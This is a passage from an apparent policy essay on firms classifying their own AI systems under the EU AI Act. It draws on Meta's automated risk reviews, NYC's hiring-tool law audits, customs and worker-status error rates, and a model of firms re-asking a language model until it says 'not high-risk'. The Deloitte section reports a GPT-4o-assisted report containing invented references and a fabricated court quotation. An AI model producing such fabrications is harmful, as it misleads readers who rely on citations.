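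The ruling bars the government from giving effect to the cancellations but does not order immediate payment of the grants. The day after the ruling, Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The American Council of Learned Societies and its fellow plaintiffs brought a related appeal over the closing of NEH offices and programmes, with argument due on 29 May 2026.

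The constitutional rules bind governments, so a private firm that misclassifies its own products does not violate the First Amendment. McMahon's reasons for refusing to separate the user from the tool apply more easily to firms, which also choose the model, write the question, decide which documents to upload and act on the answer. A provider that asked whether its CV tool was "at all" preparatory would have done much the same thing as Fox, in the opposite direction.

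### Meta's instant decisions

In May 2025 NPR reported on leaked internal documents describing a plan by Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These reviews check whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or help spread false and violent content. Until then, human reviewers generally had to approve a feature before it reached users. The available evidence covers the plan more than its results.

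Under the new process, the team building a feature fills in a questionnaire about it. The team then usually receives an "instant decision", in which an AI system identifies the risks and lists what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but a person still reviews the feature if it raises new kinds of risk or if the team wants more advice.

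This amounts to self-classification inside a single company, with the product team in the position of a provider under the AI Act and the risk department in that of the authority. The team supplies the facts and largely controls whether anyone else looks at them. Because the team wants to launch, omissions from the questionnaire will probably make a feature look safer more often than riskier.

In 2019 Meta agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The resulting order requires Meta to conduct a privacy review of each new or modified product before release and to keep a written record of the outcome. Meta remains responsible for meeting this requirement when it automates the review. It is up to the FTC to judge whether a questionnaire and an instant decision are enough to satisfy the order.

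Meta said in its defence that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated system's decisions. This design is reasonable if Meta correctly identifies which decisions are low-risk, since many changes to an app are trivial and hardly need a person's attention. However, according to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, which are hard to describe as low-risk. Decisions and oversight for the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, according to an internal announcement.

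Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. In his experience, some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. If he is right, self-assessment was already weak before the AI system, and automation makes that weakness matter more by removing the person who might have asked a follow-up question.

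In October 2025, Business Insider reported job cuts in Meta's risk organisation. The company's compliance chief linked the cuts to Meta's progress in building technical controls.

The 90% figure is the planned ceiling on automated reviews and does not measure how many decisions are wrong. Meta's audits could measure that if the auditors establish the facts themselves. Auditors who read only the questionnaire would find the decision consistent with the answers and miss every feature that the team had misdescribed. Meta does not appear to have published any audit results.

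### Deloitte's invented references

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review was compliance work, since one purpose was to establish whether the system's rules matched the law behind them. The department published the report in mid-2025, and a reader with the relevant knowledge happened to open it.

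Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He then found about twenty errors, according to the Associated Press. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

The department published a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed for the first time that the work had involved a generative AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte confirmed that some references and footnotes were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, but it did not publicly say that AI had caused the errors. AI very likely did cause them, but this is an inference from how closely they resemble known hallucinations.

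Ars Technica counted 141 sources in the original reference list and found only 127 of them in the new one. This suggests that roughly a tenth of the list was unusable, but this one report drew attention because it was bad. Nobody knows how many other consultancy reports contain invented sources, or how many were written with a model and contain none. The count also misses real sources that do not support the sentences citing them.

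The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. But in several of its corrections, Deloitte had replaced one invented reference with a handful of real ones, which suggested to Rudge that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. He did not dismiss the findings, because other evidence supported them. The review may well be right, but a reader of the first version could not have used its references to check.

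Responsibility for the report was easier to settle than its accuracy. The AI system ran under the department's licence and on its cloud account, so Deloitte could have pointed out that the client had supplied the tool. But the report was still Deloitte's, and the firm refunded part of the payment.

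## Field audits of rules that rely on self-classification

To judge whether a language model that misclassifies one product in ten is better or worse than the people it replaces, we need to know how often firms misclassify without one. Nobody seems to have measured this for the final text of the AI Act. In two older regimes, customs duties and US worker status, the broader official checks found errors in roughly 10% to 30% of the firms or goods examined. New York City's law on hiring software is the closest parallel to the AI Act's rules on recruitment, but its audits have produced no error rate.

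The reason for an error also matters, because a more accurate model would prevent only some kinds. A firm makes an honest mistake when it misunderstands the rule or its own product, and such a mistake can easily cost the firm money. It adopts a convenient reading when the rule is open to argument and it chooses the interpretation that costs it less. It evades the rule when it knows the rule applies and acts as if it did not.

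### Who decides whether Local Law 144 applies

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool in the city without a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor and notice to candidates. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit.

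The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the department's rules, this means that the employer does at least one of the following with the software's score, ranking or similar output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds

The law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and experience and a writing test 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, and never lets the score overrule the other factors, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the same tool could assess a job applicant at two employers, with the law protecting the applicant at only one. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a tool that ranks applicants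 stays high-risk even if recruiters can override it.

### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes, about as long as a determined applicant might spend. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers then checked what the students found.

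| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Even the 5% may be too high for employers of this kind, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers from an earlier search for published audits. Most of the listed employers were firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the result may not apply to shops or warehouses.

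A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), also found few audits. It took hundreds of hours and had turned up 116 audits by November 2024, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because tracking software doesn't necessarily score anyone, and a company may not use it in New York in a way that meets the law's definition.

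### What a missing notice can mean

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The right-hand column of the table applies the law's requirements to each.

| Reason nothing is visible | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if that decision is wrong |
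| It is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and is withholding it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where the students did not find them | Possibly, since the audit summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that publish, but cannot tell how many others should have.

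Self-serving readings of the law would fall in the third row. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, emailed employers for the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Many of the 23 could be right. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, and one that replied to Consumer Reports had stopped using them for New York jobs. An employer that has given up the tools does not need a favourable reading of the law to say that it does not apply.

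Some employers publicly told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which rules out only the first of the three tests. These employers might still have been outside the law, but their statement did not establish it. Their websites don't show whether they misread the rule or chose to read it that way. At least one employer was more cautious and published an audit, along with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

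The evidence of evasion comes from audits that employers seem to have withheld. Each audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below that level. Yet people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues, in interviews for the companion study *Auditing Work* (2024), that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms also described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

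Those clients had a motive to break the law, because the maximum fine for one violation that lasts all year is $547,500 ($1,500 × 365), and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. They knew that the law covered their tools, so a better classifier would have made no difference. The interviews don't show how common this is.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law up to June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook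 or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. One company could account for several of the 17 potential violations, so the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies were at fault.

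All 32 companies had already published bias audits, so presumably nearly all of them had accepted that the law covered them. The false negatives would be among employers that had decided it didn't, and neither review sampled those employers. The gap between one and 17 gives some reason to doubt that the department would have recognised a false negative, but it isn't an estimate of how many there are.

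The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it. When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

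The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because applicants can't see how an employer weighs a score and so have little basis for a complaint even when the employer is breaking the law. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

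### Sorting 106 systems under the draft AI Act

Some errors are likely simply because the rule is hard to apply. The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in business, tested this while the AI Act was still a draft. For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it took 106 examples of business AI from a public library and asked whether each was an AI system under the Act, whether the Act applied to it, whether it was prohibited and whether it was high-risk.

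The study classified 19 of 106 systems as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk (42%), and one as possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) could not be clearly classified as high-risk or low-risk. The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

The difficulty varied by department. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of the ten were unclear. Much of the doubt came from a few terms:

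- **Safety component.** Software that predicts when a machine will need repair is often not part of the machine. It was unclear whether it could still be a safety component, or whether a backup that prevents harm would change the answer.
- **Law enforcement.** Companies must by law take certain steps against money laundering. It was unclear whether software for this acts "on behalf of" the authorities.
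- **Task allocation.** The draft covered AI that allocates tasks to workers, but did not explain how this differs from recommending a task.

The 40% is the share of cases in which the classification was in doubt, not the share classified wrongly, and firms were not classifying their own products. A provider would know more about its system than a short library entry contains, so some of the 42 cases may have been unclear because facts were missing rather than because the rule was unclear. appliedAI also had an interest in the result because it was campaigning for clearer rules on behalf of business.

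Still, a firm could defend either answer in cases like these, so it can choose the more convenient one. appliedAI assumed that firms in doubt would choose the high-risk category to be safe. The 26 email replies from New York are limited evidence, but they give little support to that assumption.

appliedAI's *Trustworthy AI*, its guidance on implementing the Act, still cites the 40%, but the figure predates the final Act, its 2026 amendments and the Commission's draft guidelines. By September 2024 the project's list of systems had grown to 641, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which still dated the classification of the original 106 to before March 2023.

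### Evidence on the final text

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer study by the appliedAI Institute, classified 628 German AI startups under the final Act. The institute classified them itself, with help from a language model and manual checks, so the study can't show how accurately the startups would classify themselves without a language model.

*Self-Service or Not?* comes closer. In it, 78 employees of one large company used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the final text. Researchers watched 11 of them do this for their own real projects, and the other 67 worked alone. Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether EU product law requires an outside assessment, which decides the first route into the high-risk category. Only six of the 67 opened the contact details for an expert, although the group rated having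 such a contact very highly.

The study recorded difficulty and confidence but did not score the answers. An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues focused on accuracy, but it used a draft of the Act.

The researchers saw some honest mistakes in the smaller group. When the questionnaire asked about prohibited uses, several people considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was intended to do, and this often led them to the wrong category. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation for this error, because it makes a product look more dangerous than it is. The researchers also warn that someone who knows the term "safety component" from EU machinery law may apply that definition without noticing that the AI Act's is different. But no launch or fine depended on the participants' answers, so the study provides little evidence about whether people interpret rules in their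 own favor.

### Error rates in customs and worker status

Canadian importers choose from 7,403 classes of goods when they declare a shipment. The border agency checks some declarations at random and targets others that it considers risky. Over about 15 years of these checks, the agency found that importers had misclassified goods more than 20% of the time, according to parliament's Standing Committee on Public Accounts, which followed up on a 2017 audit around 2018. The rate for all imports is probably lower, because the targeted checks raise the average.

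Those errors cost less than the rate suggests. In 2015–16 the agency found that importers had underpaid by C$42 million. About half of that, or around 0.4% of the more than C$5 billion collected in duties, came from misclassification. But this includes only the errors the agency found. The agency had never estimated the total, which would have been hard to do from the paperwork. In *Customs Duties*, his statement to the committee as Auditor General, Ferguson (2017) said that almost 75% of the records his staff examined described the goods too vaguely to check the classification.

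An error rate of a little over 20% looks much better than the models' results in the customs benchmarks described earlier, but the comparison is loose because importers know their goods and often ship the same ones repeatedly. Brokers handled 68% of Canadian import transactions, and the agency did not assess how accurate individual brokers were, so a firm that replaces its broker with a model has no official figure for the broker's accuracy to compare with the model's.

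The committee's report attributes the errors both to weak controls and to importers who circumvented the rules, but it does not give the number due to each. The corrections that importers made themselves suggest that firms may have looked harder for errors that cost them money. In 2014–15 they made about 200,000 changes that earned them refunds, worth C$136 million, and about 20,000 that required them to pay more, worth C$55 million. The difference may also arise because importers overpay more often than they underpay, and the changes were not limited to tariff codes.

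Worker classification in the United States has been audited for longer. An employer that treats an employee as an independent contractor avoids payroll taxes and many duties under labour law. The figures below count only employees misclassified as contractors, so all the errors are false negatives.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority (IRS) estimate for 1984 | US employers generally | 15% misclassified workers, 3.4 million in total |
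| Study for the Labor Department, 2000 | Firms audited in nine states | 10% to 30% misclassified at least some employees |
| IRS employment tax audits, from fiscal year 1989 | Businesses audited under one programme | 90% misclassified at least one worker |

The first figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Gap*. The second and third come from *Employee Misclassification* (2009) and *Tax Administration* (1992), both by GAO, Congress's audit office. The 90% is probably so much higher because the IRS chose businesses it already suspected, so the first two rows are a better guide to ordinary firms. But they are old, and they count firms with at least one error rather than the share of decisions that were wrong. An employer with 200 workers has many more chances to misclassify at least one than an employer with two.

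GAO found that some businesses are confused about the rules and that others misclassify workers to get around labour laws, but it did not estimate the size of either group. A later GAO paper noted that contractors are cheaper and the rules are unclear, so the two causes can occur together. Congress has also protected some readings that favour employers. Under section 530 of the Revenue Act of 1978, an employer that meets certain conditions can generally treat a worker as a contractor for employment tax, whatever the worker's actual status.

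Employers' behavior after an official corrects them is more revealing. A business or a worker can ask the IRS to rule on the worker's status. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, examined 5,325 rulings from 2009 that the worker was an employee. Wood LLP's *IRS Inspector Urges* reports that 17% of the employers appeared to comply, 19% appeared not to, and 65% did not issue the correct forms. The last group is hard to interpret because a missing or incorrect form could be carelessness. The cases are also unusual because someone had asked for a ruling. But the employers that carried on as before had been told the answer, so a more accurate classification at the outset might not have changed what they did.

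## How classification errors could weaken self-classification regimes

Firms misclassified goods and workers long before language models existed, so using a tool that makes mistakes does not necessarily make classification less accurate. It could still weaken a law like the AI Act if firms correct its mistakes selectively. Firms have more reason to challenge a false positive than a false negative, so across thousands of firms, false positives would tend to disappear and false negatives would accumulate.

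The evidence for this argument is uneven:

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Authorities mostly learn of the systems that firms declare | The text of the Act, with an exception for registered exemptions |
| Few people can contest a wrong "not high-risk" verdict | Indirect: in court, opponents often find the errors, and a private file has no opponent |
| Firms question unwelcome verdicts more than welcome ones | Mostly inference, with a hint from Canadian customs |
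| A model can answer the same question differently | Direct, from experiments mostly on models from 2024 |
| Different models make the same mistakes | Direct, but on exam questions and true-or-false claims |
| Firms as a whole misclassify more than they would without the model | None |

The last step is the conclusion, which nobody can yet observe under the AI Act because the Annex III rules do not apply until December 2027.

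### What an authority can see

Under the AI Act, a false negative can leave a record, because providers also have to register the Annex III systems they consider exempt. But the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 49* page, has no paragraph on registering a system that the provider places outside Annex III altogether.

A model could wrongly clear the tool that ranks job applicants in at least two ways. If it classifies the ranking as a preparatory task, the provider still has to register the tool and document its reasoning. An inspector browsing the database might wonder why a recruitment product is listed as doing only preparatory work, and ask for the file. If the model instead classifies the tool as a document organiser unrelated to recruitment, there is no entry for an inspector to notice and no file to request. The firm is therefore less likely to hear about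 the second error, even though it is further from the truth.

The EU nearly removed the registration duty for exempted systems in 2026. Its data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), opposed the removal, arguing that it would encourage providers to "unduly claim exemptions to avoid public scrutiny". The legislature kept the duty but reduced the information providers must enter. Recital 22 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* still calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

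The bodies' warning was a prediction about incentives, and they offered no measurements to support it. If they were right, keeping the duty only shifts the incentive. A provider that wants to avoid scrutiny now gains more from a finding that its system is outside Annex III than from an exemption.

An authority can re-examine a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the provider wrongly classified it as not high-risk. For an unregistered system, that reason has to come from outside the database, such as from a complaint, a journalist or the authority's own search of the market. Outsiders can help less with systems for biometrics, law enforcement and migration, because those entries go into a section of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open.

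Customers might check a vendor's classification, a possibility the argument tends to leave out. An employer that buys a ranking tool has its own duties if the tool is high-risk, so a cautious legal department might question the vendor's classification. But an exemption also saves the employer work, so the employer has much less reason to challenge the classification than a party to a lawsuit has to challenge its opponent's claims.

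### Ten thousand systems and three questions

Suppose that firms sell 10,000 AI systems, 1,000 of them truly high-risk, and use the same tool to classify each system once. If the tool catches 90% of the high-risk systems, it misses 100.

The 90% figure is an assumption, close to the 88% that Davvetas and colleagues measured on machine-written descriptions. They present that run more as a showcase for their dataset than as an evaluation.

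Now suppose that firms treat an unwelcome verdict as doubtful. A firm that gets "high-risk" asks again, up to three times in all, and files the first "not high-risk" answer it receives. If each answer is independent of the ones before it, this happens to the 1,000 high-risk systems:

1. The first question clears 100 of them by mistake and leaves 900.
2. The second question clears 10% of the 900, which is another 90, and leaves 810.
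3. The third question clears 10% of the 810, which is another 81.

missed systems = 1,000 × (1 − 0.9³) = 271

No firm has lied, and each may have had a decent reason to ask the model again, because its first description was incomplete or the answer contained an obvious slip. The bias comes entirely from firms stopping once the answer is "not high-risk", even though those that got this answer the first time had the same reasons to ask again.

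Asking again also removes false positives, which is why the practice can look responsible from inside the firm. Suppose that the tool wrongly flags 10% of the 9,000 other systems as well:

| | One question | Up to three questions |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems found | 900 | 729 |
| High-risk systems missed | 100 | 271 |
| Other systems wrongly flagged | 900 | 9 |
| Share of final "high-risk" verdicts that are correct | 50% | 99% |

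If a firm asks once and gets a "high-risk" verdict, there is an even chance that the verdict is wrong, so the firm's doubts are reasonable. Asking up to three times cuts total errors from 1,000 to 280. This spares 891 firms an unnecessary conformity assessment, but the people affected by 171 more high-risk systems lose the protections they were meant to have under the law.

It would also mislead an authority that checks only the systems registered as high-risk. In this example, the authority would see the share of correct classifications rise from half to nearly all. Since its sample would not include the 271 missing systems, it might conclude that self-classification was working unusually well.

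Plain repetition can produce at most 271 misses if the tool averages 90% accuracy. In practice, a model will probably be stable on clear cases and unstable on borderline ones. If it always catches 800 of the systems and catches each of the other 200 half the time, the average is still 90%. After three questions, only 25 of the 200 are still classified as high-risk, so the tool misses 175 in total. Rewording can cause more misses than repetition, because a firm can steer the later questions towards the answer it wants, and the tool's accuracy may fall with each attempt.

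The effect also depends on how many firms re-ask. If errors are independent, each additional 10% of firms that re-ask adds about 17 missed systems, so the tool misses about 134 if 20% of firms do it.

No published study seems to have measured how often firms ask a model the same legal question again after an unwelcome answer. The closest evidence is that Canadian importers corrected their customs declarations mostly in their own favour, though this may have other causes. A software vendor could measure re-asking from its logs by comparing how often customers resubmit a product after each type of verdict.

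### Mistakes that many firms share

If the tool's errors are systematic, it misses the same 100 systems however many times firms ask. That is fewer than the 271 it would miss if its errors were independent, but the 100 may all be alike.

Suppose the 1,000 high-risk systems come in ten types of 100 each. The tool classifies nine types correctly but always misclassifies applicant-ranking software as performing a preparatory task, so it still identifies 90% of the high-risk systems. But every seller of ranking software gets the same wrong answer, and a job applicant loses the Act's protections at every employer that uses such software. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across all 1,000 systems, about 90 of the 100 ranking systems would be classified correctly.

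Firms could use different models, but those models may still fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Models from the same company were more alike, but accurate models also tended to share errors across companies. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be the same across models.

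Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

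Voting would have helped a firm that did not know which model was best, since the average model scored about 75%, so the researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is a little too strong. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which leaves only about five that all 15 got wrong. These results make it less likely that firms using different models would all miss the same type of system.

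Neither the 60% nor the 87% transfers directly to a yes-or-no classification, where two wrong answers always match. What matters is how often two models are wrong about the same systems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for this:

share of cases both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, suppose a firm asks two tools that each miss 10% of high-risk systems:

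| Correlation (ρ) | Both tools miss | At least one tool misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 10 | 190 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 163 |
| 1 (the same errors) | 100 | 100 |

A cautious firm accepts "not high-risk" only if both tools agree, so the middle column gives its misses. A firm that files whichever answer it prefers needs only one tool to return "not high-risk", so the right-hand column gives its misses. When the tools share errors, a second opinion helps the cautious firm less, but a firm that shops for answers also gains less. Having many different models on the market makes it easier both to get a useful second opinion and to shop for a preferred answer.

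A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for simpler tasks. When Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true-or-false claims, errors in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.25. The researchers also used simple classifiers, called probes, to read verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. The second model's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family.

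No one appears to have calculated this correlation for classification under the AI Act. Doing so would require several models' verdicts on the same systems and a reliable answer key, which is much harder to get than the verdicts.

#### What the hiring model implies for compliance

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which makes the best-known theoretical argument about shared algorithms, models two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires one person. Each firm can use its own human ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

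Suppose candidate A is the best, B is second and C is third, but the algorithm ranks them A, C, B. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire A and C. If one firm uses its own ranking and puts B first, they hire A and B, which is better overall.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen on average as well as in a single unlucky case. Under two conditions on how the rankings err, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators but leaves the two firms with worse hires overall than if neither used it. Each firm still does best to adopt it, whatever the other firm does. This is not true of every more accurate algorithm, since one that is accurate enough will still improve the hires.

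The proof depends on competition for the same people. A second firm that uses the same ranking gets the next person on the list, when an independent ranking might have found someone better. Providers classifying their systems do not compete in this way, because one provider's correct verdict takes nothing away from another's. In the example of 10,000 systems, asking the tool once about each system gives 100 expected misses whether the errors are shared or independent. The theorem therefore does not show that a common compliance tool would lower accuracy. It supports only the weaker point that accuracy for one user is not enough to judge a tool that everyone uses.

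Even for hiring, other researchers dispute how serious the problem is. In a reply summarised by Kim and colleagues, Peng and Garg argue that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average because those with offers have more employers to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare lost in a related hiring market and concludes that a shared algorithm seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models of the problem.

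These replies are about averages, but under a law that protects fundamental rights, it also matters who bears the errors. In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, 20 employers each picked a language model at random to rank CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of these applicants may have been poor matches for the job, so the 20% is not a rate of wrongful exclusion, but it illustrates how rejections by many separate employers can fall on the same people.

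Shared errors do have one advantage for an authority. If 100 systems are misclassified because of the same misreading of condition (d), one investigation could expose them all and one correction by the software vendor could fix their classifications, whereas 100 unrelated mistakes would each require an investigation. But the authority first has to examine at least one of the systems and recognise the reading as wrong, even though every firm in the market relies on it.

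### Files that look like compliance

In *Working Law* (2016), the American scholar Lauren Edelman described how US employers responded to civil rights laws by adopting policies, complaint procedures and training. Some of these measures reduced discrimination, but others were mainly symbols of compliance. Courts increasingly treated the existence of such measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations subject to a law help to determine what it means.

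Scholars of financial regulation have pointed to three conditions from her work that make symbolic compliance more likely, and classification under the AI Act meets all of them:

- **Ambiguous law.** Firms and their advisers can argue about phrases such as "materially influence" and "preparatory task".
- **No clear measure of the outcome.** An authority cannot look up the true category of a product and compare it with the provider's answer.
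- **Intermediaries.** Consultants and software vendors interpret the rules on behalf of many firms at once.

With a language model, a firm needs only an afternoon to produce a long, well-organised assessment that cites the right recitals, so an inspector can no longer judge from its length how much thought went into it. The assessment could also protect the firm, because the draft guidelines tie penalties for misclassification to intent to circumvent the rules. A provider with ten pages of plausible reasoning can more easily claim an honest mistake.

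The reading might then spread. If several hundred providers register ranking tools as preparatory, their entries become examples that advisers cite and other models retrieve. An overworked authority might accept them as normal practice. This is an inference from what happened in employment law, and the high-risk rules have no enforcement history to test it against.

Later commentators on Edelman's work have been more optimistic about internal procedures. They point out that such procedures do not always harm the people a law protects, and ask when a symbolic structure might become effective. A written assessment under the AI Act could become effective even if the firm only wanted a document for the file, because a product manager who has to answer a direct question about profiling may notice for the first time that the product profiles people.

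Law professor Kenneth Bamberger examined compliance software in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010). A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, called the article essential reading after the financial crisis because it covered "private and obscure technologies" that most debate about new rules and institutions had left out.

The vendor of a compliance assistant chooses the model, the legal texts and the wording of the instructions, and neither the customer nor the authority normally sees them. In the humanities grants case, the words "at all" in a prompt greatly widened a category for about 1,200 grants. A vendor could just as easily narrow a category by instructing its model to look for every exemption that might apply. Thousands of firms would then receive a favourable reading of the law without having asked for one.

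### When a flawed tool still finds more

The comparison so far has been between the tool and either a perfect classifier or the same tool used more carefully. But for many firms, the alternative to using the tool may be no check at all.

Suppose that without the tool, only 40% of firms check their systems by hand, catching 95% of the high-risk ones, while the rest assume the rules do not apply to them. If high-risk systems are spread evenly, the firms that check have 400 of the 1,000 and find 380. The misused tool, with three questions and independent errors, finds 729. On these numbers, a regime in which firms use the tool to shop for answers protects far more people than one in which most firms never check.

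The comparison reverses if every firm would otherwise check by hand. Hand checks would find 950 systems, compared with 729 when firms misuse the tool and 900 when they ask it a single honest question.

If fewer than about 77% of firms would check by hand (729 ÷ 950), the tool finds more than manual checking would, even when firms misuse it. If firms use the tool properly, the threshold rises to about 95%.

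Both comparisons assume that every firm adopts the tool, which may not happen. The result changes a great deal depending on who does:

| Situation | High-risk systems found: one question | High-risk systems found: up to three questions |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, 40% of firms check by hand | 380 | 380 |
| Every firm uses the tool | 900 | 729 |
| Only the firms that used to check by hand switch to the tool | 360 | 292 |
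| Only the firms that never checked start to use the tool | 920 | 817 |
| No tool, every firm checks by hand | 950 | 950 |

The third row is the worst case for the law. Firms that already have compliance staff may well be the first to buy compliance software, since they know about the rules and have a budget to cut. If they replace their lawyers with the tool while other firms still ignore the question, fewer systems will be found, even if the tool is used honestly. The fourth row is the best case for the tool, because there the tool adds checks without replacing any.

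Some evidence supports the idea that the tool would reach firms that cannot check well by hand. *Self-Service or Not?* concludes that correct classification takes a combination of legal, technical and industry knowledge that small firms in particular often lack. Of the ten participants in the observed part of that study who answered a follow-up survey, only half felt confident classifying a system with a questionnaire as self-service support. They worked for a company with more than 100,000 employees, so a start-up would probably find the task harder.

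The assumed 95% detection rate for hand checks is generous. If people caught only 80% of high-risk systems, universal hand checking would find 800, more than the misused tool but fewer than the tool used honestly. The older audits of customs and worker status measure different things, so they can't provide a replacement for the 95%, but they give little reason to expect human classification to be nearly perfect.

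Some false negatives would remain under every assumption, because no tool can correct deliberate evasion. The example leaves out evasion and assumes every firm that uses the tool will accept "high-risk" after the third attempt.

The result therefore depends mainly on what firms would do without the tool, and secondarily on which firms adopt it and how they respond to unfavorable answers. What they would do without it is hard to measure. In New York, for example, nobody can say how many employers without a visible audit report had correctly decided that the hiring law did not cover them.

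## Legal designs for automated classification

Some firms may never ask whether a law covers them because lawyers are expensive. If a language model could answer the question for almost nothing, more firms might ask, and legislatures could worry less about the burden their rules create. Legal scholars have begun to design laws around that prospect, while the EU has debated how much authorities should see of the classifications firms make themselves.

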